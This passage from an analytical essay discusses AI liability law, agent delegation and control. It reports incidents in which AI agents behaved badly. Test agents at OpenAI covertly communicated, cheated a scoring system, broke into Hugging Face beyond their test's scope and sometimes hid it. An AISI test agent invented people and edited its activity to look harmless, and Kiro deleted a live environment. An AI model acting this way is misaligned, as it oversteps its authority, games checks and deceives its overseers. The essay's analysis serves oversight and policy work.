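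One of the coordinated suits concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Both estates have sued, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. A defence that the user misused ChatGPT might count against his estate, but it has less force against hers, because she had agreed to no terms of use. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit run alongside hers in the state court, without ruling on the merits of either.

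### Product or service?

OpenAI has also argued that strict liability doesn't apply to ChatGPT. In February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that 41 suits followed, and that in November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss them, arguing in part that ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a fixed, tangible product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made a similar argument in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

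This defence fits badly with the tool view, because people who compare AI with cars and scalpels can't easily exempt its makers from the law that covers the makers of those tools. The defence does have a point, since a carmaker sells a car and has little to do with it afterwards, while OpenAI runs every conversation on its own computers and can change the model overnight. But that gives OpenAI more control than a carmaker has, which is a reason for it to bear more responsibility.

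The Tumbler Ridge suits depend on this control. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the attacker's account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says that the case did not meet its threshold for a report and that it had no legal duty to warn. Existing law on tools offers little help here, because a shop that sells hammers doesn't see what its customers say about them. But if developers could be liable for every threat they failed to report, they would probably send the police many innocent conversations, since many people write violent fiction or vent their anger. On 17 December, the judge will hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia.

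Some plaintiffs can avoid the question of whether AI is a product, because a company that sells a service can also deceive its customers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging mainly that it had made unfounded claims about safety. The states also blame sycophancy, which they present as a way to keep people using ChatGPT.

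### New rules in Europe and California

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the developer's computers. The argument that ChatGPT is an online service rather than a product would therefore fail there. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release.

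Proving a defect in a language model could be impossible for a family with no access to it. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the harm. The company can try to rebut the presumption. It stays responsible for defects caused by its later updates, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it can't exclude this liability in its terms of use. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

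The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to private individuals:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's design contributes to a teenager's death | Yes, if the family can establish the defect and its effect |
| A user develops a psychological illness that a doctor recognises | Yes, on the same condition |
| A coding agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes a firm's customer records | No, because the data served professional purposes |
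| An airline's chatbot describes a refund rule wrongly | No, because the customer only lost money |
| A benefits system wrongly refuses an application | No, for the same reason |

People rely on national law or contracts for harm that the directive doesn't cover. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

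It is also unclear how the directive applies to bad advice. Its preamble distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a reader injured her foot after an Austrian newspaper advised people with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not the physical paper. Courts will have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to chatbots. A developer might argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. An injured user could reply that a journalist wrote the horseradish column, while the software itself generates the chatbot's answers, so a dangerous answer can be evidence of a defect in the software.

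California's narrower rule, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore makes the tool view's principle a rule of litigation, and it would rule out the argument that Rivers understood Air Canada to be making.

AB 316 may not change many results, because defendants seldom need the argument it rules out, that the AI acted autonomously. The law expressly lets them dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was also at fault. OpenAI's main defences in the death and shooting cases (misuse, free speech, no duty to warn, not a product) remain available. The law will matter more if companies begin to argue that an agent chose its own course without being told to.

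### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly answer for what a machine does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew enough about how it would behave and had enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns acts on rules that it acquired from experience, and neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict or control what it will do.
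3. So for some of the harm such machines do, there is nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to choose between giving up these machines and facing a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill. He was thinking mainly of machines that keep learning while in use. Most language models don't, but their answers are unpredictable enough for his second premise to apply.

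The court cases give little support to the conclusion, however. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, and seldom whether it could have foreseen the exact event. The lawyers in *Mata* could have found out in minutes that the cases ChatGPT invented did not exist, even though nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen those particular cases. Nobody at Air Canada chose the words about bereavement fares, but any company that lets a chatbot answer questions about refunds can foresee that some answers will be wrong. The developers in *Raine* and *Garcia* could foresee that some vulnerable teenagers would become attached to a chatbot and talk to it about suicide, without being able to predict each sentence. Matthias's first premise is therefore too strict if it requires knowledge of the individual output.

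The premise is more plausible when the kind of harm is new, because a developer that has never seen a system cause it may have had no reason to test for it. The gap should narrow with each incident, since the next developer can no longer say the harm was unexpected.

Strict liability is the usual answer for harm that nobody could foresee. Under German law, the keeper of a pet dog must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper chose to have a dog, and it would be unfair to leave the cost with the stranger it bit. The EU directive applies similar reasoning to AI. Under its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced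 enough to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Developers who understand their models poorly might find this defence attractive, though member states have some room to exclude it.

Matthias could reply that making someone pay is different from holding them responsible. The dog's keeper owes money but deserves no blame, and some families want an admission of wrongdoing more than they want compensation. Strict liability can't give them that admission. But people already live with accidents for which somebody pays and nobody is to blame, and these don't seem to be a reason to give up the machines. In the cases that have reached the courts so far, the greater difficulty has been that several people and companies could each have prevented the harm, and each can blame another.

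### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest person working with it may take the blame, despite having had little control over it. She named the idea after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame instead protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

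In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving, and that the company had supervised its operators poorly. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

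Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had given her the task that Bainbridge thought people could do for only about half an hour, and it could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention. The company paid Herzberg's family a settlement, but only Vasquez was held criminally responsible.

Elish's idea fits some of the AI cases much better than others. The lawyers in *Mata* were not a crumple zone, because they had the time, training and means to check. A junior lawyer whose firm tells her to draft five briefs a day with AI is closer to one, so the *Ayinde* judges were right to bring in the managers. In *Flycatcher* the damage also reached the lawyer's client, who had written none of the briefs, although clients choose their lawyers and can sue them.

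In *Raine*, the company that designed, trained and ran the system says its user, a 16-year-old boy, caused the harm by misusing it. If the court accepts this, the blame will fall on a user who had almost no control over the product. The court could prevent this crumple zone by rejecting the argument, as Rivers rejected Air Canada's claim that Moffatt should have followed the link.

The benefits caseworker with half a minute for each file would fit Elish's description almost perfectly. The conditions for effective oversight, such as enough time and real authority, are also a good test of whether to blame her. An employer that withholds any of them should answer for the errors she misses as a result. But Elish's idea goes too far if it excuses everyone who works with a machine. Someone who had everything needed to catch the mistake, like the lawyer in Louisiana, is still responsible for failing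 to check.

### Could the machine be liable?

If blame keeps falling on the wrong people, the law could in theory hold the machine responsible. Companies are already legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good the damage they cause. If a machine had its own insurance or funds, victims could sue it without anyone having to work out whether the user, the deployer or the developer was at fault.

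In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued against making AI systems legal persons. They accepted that lawmakers could do it, since the law has treated ships and temple idols as persons for some purposes, but thought it would do more harm than good. A company could assign its riskiest work to a machine with few assets and let it take the liability, leaving the victim with little to collect. They also doubted that a court could hold a machine to account. A fine wouldn't deter software that doesn't care about money, and nobody knows what it would mean to punish it.

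A fine changes what a company does because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. Supporters of legal personhood for AI can point out that a company doesn't feel a fine either, but a machine's personhood would help only if the law also reached the people behind it, and then it would add little. Victims can already end up with nothing when a legal person fails. The International Tin Council, which several governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds, and the House of Lords held that its creditors could not sue those governments in the English courts.

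Bryson's argument is stronger for practical purposes because it doesn't depend on what machines are like inside. It holds even for an AI that plans and adapts better than a person, as long as penalties don't affect its behaviour as they affect ours. If a future system did respond to penalties, part of the argument would weaken, though its owners could still use it to shield themselves from liability. Ning and Ding's proposal to give the most autonomous systems limited legal personality would have to solve that problem first. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah barred its public authorities from recognising it in 2024.

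Insurance is the part of the proposal that would help victims most, and it doesn't require a new kind of legal person. Many countries require car owners to have insurance so that someone can pay when the driver can't. Lawmakers could require similar insurance from companies that develop or deploy AI for risky purposes, which might have protected anyone with a claim against Character.AI when it went bankrupt. Insurers would then need to estimate how often such systems cause harm, and they still have very little data for most uses of AI.

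## AI agents: when the user delegates action

The risk of using an AI agent depends partly on what its user allows it to do. A user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but when she gives an agent a whole task and the permissions to carry it out, the agent acts before she can check its work, except at the steps she approves.

### Information and authority

Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, told The New Indian Express that the crucial distinction is between giving an agent information and giving it authority. An AI that drafts an email needs only information, while one that sends it also has authority.

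Suppose an office manager has 200 supplier invoices to pay. She can give an AI the invoices and order records and ask which invoices don't match. If it gets one wrong, she can still notice before she pays. Or she can give it access to the company's bank account and tell it to pay the correct ones. The same model may make the same mistakes in both cases, but in the second it can pay an incorrect invoice before she has a chance to notice.

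Permissions also tend to be wider than the task. An agent that can use the account to pay the 200 suppliers can also pay anybody else. A manager who gives a human assistant the same access relies on the assistant's common sense to stay within the task. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher at IIIT-Hyderabad, gives the example of a company that tells an agent to reduce its computing costs. The agent might shut down systems the company needs, because nobody told it not to.

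The same permissions can be more dangerous with a more capable model. Kanneganti imagines an AI that has to clean a house and is allowed to enter only through the front door. If the door is locked, an older system might stop, a more capable one might look for a spare key, and an even more capable one might try another way in. A company should therefore reconsider what its agent can access when it switches to a newer model, even if the task hasn't changed.

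Delegating authority can also make it harder to stop a mistake. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, had watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk despite her repeated commands to stop. The model processes a typed command as more text and may fail to act on it. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox stops the deletions whatever the model does, but the user has to know how to do it quickly, and it doesn't bring back the deleted emails.

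### How errors compound

An agent may take a hundred steps to finish a task. If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then for *n* steps:

chance of finishing without an error = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time. To finish nine out of ten such tasks without an error, it has to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

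The formula underestimates an agent's chance of success when the agent repairs its own mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty program often sees an error message and tries again. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to 82%. But a payment to the wrong supplier produces no error message. Errors may also not be independent, since an agent that misreads the currency on the first invoice may do the same on the other 199.

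The manager can use this to decide where to put approvals. If only two of the hundred steps are irreversible, such as sending the money and deleting the old records, she can approve those two and let the agent do the rest. However, those two steps depend on the earlier ones. If the approval screen shows only a name and an amount, she can't see that the agent took the amount from the wrong invoice, so she needs to see the invoice as well.

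### Capability and reliability

Developers usually report an agent's average success rate, but users can't tell from that rate when the agent will fail. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and fails at the other 20, so its user can learn which tasks to keep for herself. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its user has to check everything.

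*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistance such as web research and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers excluded another 24 airline tasks that contained errors.

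| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low in all models |
| Robustness | Rephrased the instructions, simulated faults, changed data formats | Most models coped well with faults and formats, but many did not cope well with rephrasing |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
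| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

The measure of consistency for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

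Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score excludes safety, one of the areas with the clearest progress, because an average would hide rare disasters.

The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence of how reliable agents are in ordinary offices. It covers two benchmarks, with one setup for each, and other setups might give different results. The results also depend partly on how the researchers chose to define and combine the measures, and two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued that poor reliability slows the adoption of AI.

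They recommend demanding more reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. They also point out that a reliable agent can still behave badly, since it can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing something its user never wanted.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon had an ordinary workplace accident with an AI agent in December 2025. The Financial Times reported it the following February, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the system ran. The interruption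 lasted 13 hours.

Amazon disputed this in a public reply, saying the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. The Financial Times had also reported at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

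Amazon's account of the outage, which emphasises Kiro's excessive access, is largely compatible with the newspaper's, which emphasises Kiro's decision to delete the environment. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, explains that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than intended. On this account, the outage required both the excessive access and the decision to delete the environment.

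Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but replied that an AI agent had made this one. The difference matters because employers give engineers wide permissions partly on the trust that they will leave most of those permissions unused. An engineer who finds that she can delete a live system will usually ask a colleague before doing it. An agent acting with her permissions lacks her caution, so an access mistake that had been harmless for years can start to cause harm.

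Amazon's explanation still supports the tool view in one respect, because the people who deployed Kiro could fix the problem. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the company added "numerous safeguards" afterwards. But if "user error" covers every case in which an agent had too much access, hardly any accident could count as the agent's. The label also gives a company a reason not to investigate what the agent did. The internal report on the outage never became public. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon documents for a meeting about a "trend of incidents" had at first named changes made with generative AI as a factor, and that someone had removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

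### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. It had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not yet know which model was behind them.

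Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI then invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found an unsanctioned way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and 688 agents took part in the attack, according to Newsbeast's Greek news report *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*.

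OpenAI had mistakenly given the agents some tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The investigators found that the agents had already worked out a general way to cheat and were trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as part of the agents' research into cheating. Early reports had assumed that the agents attacked it to steal the answers. Many agents wrote in their messages that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test, but with few exceptions they took part anyway.

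This evidence is unusually detailed, but it has limits. OpenAI chose which week the investigators should examine. METR took no payment, but its team had only six days on OpenAI's premises and far more records than it could read. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search the records. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

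Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, about an incident during its own cyber testing that summer. An agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged real people to get them to run malicious code, which AISI had never seen before. AISI eventually caught the agent through a security alert.

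The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies. That is about one run in 47,000, so a million runs at the same rate would produce about 21 break-ins. Because the figure comes from tests, we can't use it to estimate how often an agent in an accounts department would do anything similar. More broadly, METR had already documented 44 incidents in May in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

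### Negligence, or a failure of alignment?

Many commentators blame the operators when an AI agent causes harm. In *AI risks are real, but they're not what you think*, an opinion piece for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, Karu argues that there are no rogue agents, only software that somebody launched with poor instructions and inadequate constraints. Similarly, if a hammer falls off a scaffold and hits someone, a person left it there or built the scaffold badly.

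Karu's other comparison, between an AI agent and a dog, weakens his argument. Someone who throws a ball for a Labrador can expect the dog to jump over a low fence rather than set the fence on fire. An AI agent, he writes, may take a step that a person would find absurd, because it seems to help with the task. This describes the danger well, but it makes it hard to blame the danger entirely on poor instructions. Dog owners don't need to list every absurd step in advance, and nobody could do so for an agent. An agent's operator can be negligent about access and monitoring, but an incomplete list of prohibitions is not negligence if a complete one is impossible.

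In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) also reject the word "rogue", but for a different reason. They think the problem lies in what language models can't do. They see a contradiction in the usual fear of a system intelligent enough to overpower people but so literal that it pursues a harmless request to a ruinous end. A truly general intelligence, they argue, would notice that the plan had become absurd and question it. In their view, a language model can't do this. It extends a "plot" its instructions began, and can't take responsibility for the plot as its own.

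This would explain why hundreds of agents kept working on impossible tasks instead of reporting that something was wrong. It fits less well with the messages in which agents noted that the attack was out of scope. Archer and Suhendra could reply that producing the words "out of scope" is different from letting those words change the plan. But a few agents did hold back, which suggests that the models' limits are less absolute than the argument requires. Even if the feared superintelligence is a contradiction, a system doesn't have to be generally intelligent to do damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild part of its network.

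Many AI safety researchers see the incident mainly as a failure of *alignment*, which means making an AI system itself pursue what its developers and users intend. On this view, a better sandbox would have prevented this attack but left the agents just as ready to try. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do and what drives them, told reporters that the problem may have a deeper cause, since OpenAI's agents had also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one involving a protein database and another involving a spreadsheet. The design of any one test probably doesn't explain cheating across such different tasks.

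Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" on her blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last. Compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She had studied the records closely, but there is no scale for checking that judgement. The evidence for misaligned behaviour is stronger than the evidence for how far it will go. The agents knew they were exceeding the limits of the test and sometimes tried to hide it, but they were trying to pass, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they sought power for its own sake.

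These explanations are more compatible than the argument between their supporters suggests, since the agents could have been misaligned and OpenAI could also have been careless.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's position

Kapoor and Narayanan combined the two views in a September 2026 essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions, and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also agree with safety researchers that such incidents call for urgent action, because controlling agents is an unsolved problem that will get harder as agents improve.

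Their main distinction is between alignment, which changes the model, and *control*, which covers measures outside the model that limit what it can do, such as least privilege and monitoring. They think an additional dollar would do more good if companies spent it on control, and they want investment in three areas:

- research into ways of controlling more capable agents
- turning existing research and known techniques into tools that people can easily use
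- changes inside organisations to make sure they actually use those tools

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI control to become both a profession and a part of every job, as cybersecurity has. They also propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves, to slow them down where they are reckless. Companies should be liable for what their agents do, and lawmakers should make this clear. Liability, alignment and control would not stop a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to do harm. To counter such misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan want better defences against particular dangers, starting with cyberattacks and including biological risks and military AI.

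Placing liability on the company has a long history. English coroners' juries once ordered the forfeiture of any object that had caused a death, and in 1841 a jury valued one such locomotive at £1,000. Parliament abolished the practice five years later and gave bereaved families the right to sue instead.

Kapoor and Narayanan also list what they got wrong in 2025. They paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, as opposed to after release. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as cybersecurity, because they did not take its unevenness seriously enough.

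Kapoor and Narayanan still defend their claim that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for people to notice and react. They think the incidents support it because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This argument is only partly convincing. The agents left tens of thousands of messages, but OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was under way, and traces are useful only if somebody looks at them in time. Kapoor and Narayanan treat it as an open question whether companies will now change, and say the answer will test their framework.

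Their preference for control is harder to assess. Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in one test run in 1,000, and the controls stop 99% of those attempts. A forbidden action then succeeds in one run in 100,000. Halving the attempts through better alignment would lower that rate exactly as much as halving the share of attempts the controls miss, so the choice depends on which takes less work. Control probably does while companies neglect precautions they already know about, but that advantage will shrink once they have taken them.

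The calculation also assumes that agents work alone. If each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding a gap in the controls, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents can communicate, a gap found by one becomes available to all. Controls that look excellent in tests with one agent may therefore fail with many. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Kapoor and Narayanan would accept part of this, which is why they want new research as well as better use of existing methods.

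### When the operator is also the developer

Training users would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had trained the models, set the tasks and run the computers, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. Few organisations know more about AI agents. AISI's job is to test such models, though it did not develop the one it was testing. If even these operators lost control of their agents, ordinary companies can't expect to keep control through AI literacy alone.

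A defender of the tool view can answer that experts have accidents with tools too. Chemists cause explosions in laboratories, and the usual remedy is stricter procedure. Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that known precautions would have been enough supports this answer. So the incidents don't refute the claims that people should keep AI under control or that a person or company must be accountable for it.

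They do count against describing these agents as instruments whose safety depends mainly on use. OpenAI supplied the goal but did not foresee what the agents would do to reach it, and it could not stop them because it did not know they were doing anything wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI is a tool we can and should remain in control of. The case does not weaken the claim that we should, but our ability to do so now depends on precautions that one of the richest developers in the world failed to take. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected market forces to do much to spread such precautions. Here the intrusion happened to another company, which weakened OpenAI's incentive to take them.

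The tests were also very different from normal work, because OpenAI had asked its agents to find and exploit security weaknesses. Agents with ordinary tasks may behave much better. But the cheating on the spreadsheet test is a reason not to assume that only hacking tasks bring out this behaviour, and the Kiro outage happened during routine work.

The office manager can't retrain her agent, but she can limit its authority. An instruction such as "pay only invoices that match an order" is a request that the model will probably follow. A limit that the bank enforces applies even if the model ignores its instructions. She could start by having the agent prepare payments for her approval and, once it has a good record, let it pay existing suppliers up to £500 a day. If she checks the account every Friday, she can lose at most £3,500 (seven days at £500) before she notices, however unreliable the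 agent turns out to be. This holds only if the agent can't change the limit or the list of suppliers.

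## Proposals to keep AI a tool by design

*Tool AI* is AI that developers design to inform or assist people and not to pursue goals on its own. The office manager treats her agent as a tool by limiting what it can do with the bank account, but she could instead buy a program that compares invoices with orders and has no way to pay anyone. The two limits differ in how easily someone can remove them. She can raise her agent's daily allowance, but to make the invoice checker pay suppliers she would have to connect it to other software. Tool AI therefore protects people only if making that connection is hard or someone prevents it.

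### Karnofsky's definition and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky gave the idea its best-known form in 2012, when he helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making superintelligent AI "friendly" to people. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer option, and he distinguished a tool from an agent by what each does after an identical first step:

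1. Both calculate which action would best achieve a given aim, using the data they have.
2. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He argued that the program has no reason to trick the user, because it isn't trying to maximise anything in the world.

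He believed that nearly all software worked this way, and that programmers could probably build very advanced AI the same way by leaving out the instruction to execute. The institute's own plan worried him much more. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that a superintelligent agent was friendly, because nobody could test the theory before relying on it.

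Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "summarise for the user" is easy to say in English but hard to program. In his example, a program proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. No human can verify this by reading the sequence, so the program has to select what to tell people, and its programmers have to define what counts as a good explanation. If they define it by what happens afterwards, the program may select explanations that mislead. If they define it by accuracy alone, a gloomy prediction may come true because the user believed it. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

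He also disputed that software usually waits for approval. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a person approving each change. People overlook this because they notice only the small part of software that interacts with them.

Yudkowsky's first point has held up well. Google Maps is not rewarded for pleasing drivers, but a sycophantic chatbot such as GPT-4o can mislead its users even when it is only allowed to write. Karnofsky's definition also assumes that programmers can separate the calculation from the summary, but in a language model the same network produces both the plan and the words that recommend it.

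Karnofsky later changed his mind about the distinction between tools and agents, which he had once suspected was the reason experts seemed unconcerned about AI risk (*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, 2016). In the longer document behind that post, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he added that he had not seen AI researchers use the argument. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards. It seemed to him that this technique might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought it more likely than before that the approach would be infeasible.

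### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen went further in 2016. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people who build or use tools will keep coming under pressure to give them more freedom, for two reasons. ("Want" is a figure of speech.)

The first reason is that agents are worth more to buyers. Gwern points out that a traveller wants to reach her destination without driving, rather than to get directions. A person who approves each action also becomes a bottleneck, and as the program improves, that person may add more errors than they remove. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first used the machine to check their own moves, and later chose among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

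The second reason is that systems that can act also learn and compute better. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always choose only to report, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps.

One way acting helps a program is by letting it choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a new alloy melts. If it measures at random temperatures, it needs about 2,000 measurements to narrow the answer to one degree on average. If it can pick each temperature, it starts at 500, continues with 250 or 750, and needs only ten measurements. In general, for an error of size ε, the number of examples needed can fall from proportional to 1/ε to proportional to log(1/ε). Gwern's other examples include AlphaGo, which learned to play Go at a professional level by predicting human moves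 but became superhuman by playing against itself.

This second argument uses "action" very broadly. Gwern counts a program's decisions about which part of a picture to examine, or how long to keep computing, as actions. Neither decision gives the program any power outside the computer, and a program that has played millions of games against itself can still only suggest a move. Karnofsky had allowed for this too, since his tool could explain which further data it needed and let people collect them. So a good tool may need a lot of freedom in its own computations, but that doesn't show it needs access to anyone's bank account. The short proof also assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which is the ability that failed in the attack on Hugging Face.

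*Tools want to become agents*, a post on the same forum, makes a related argument. When a user asks an AI tool for the best plan, the AI itself is an unusually powerful resource, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The user can refuse, but she will have what looks like an excellent reason to agree.

### What developers have sold since 2025

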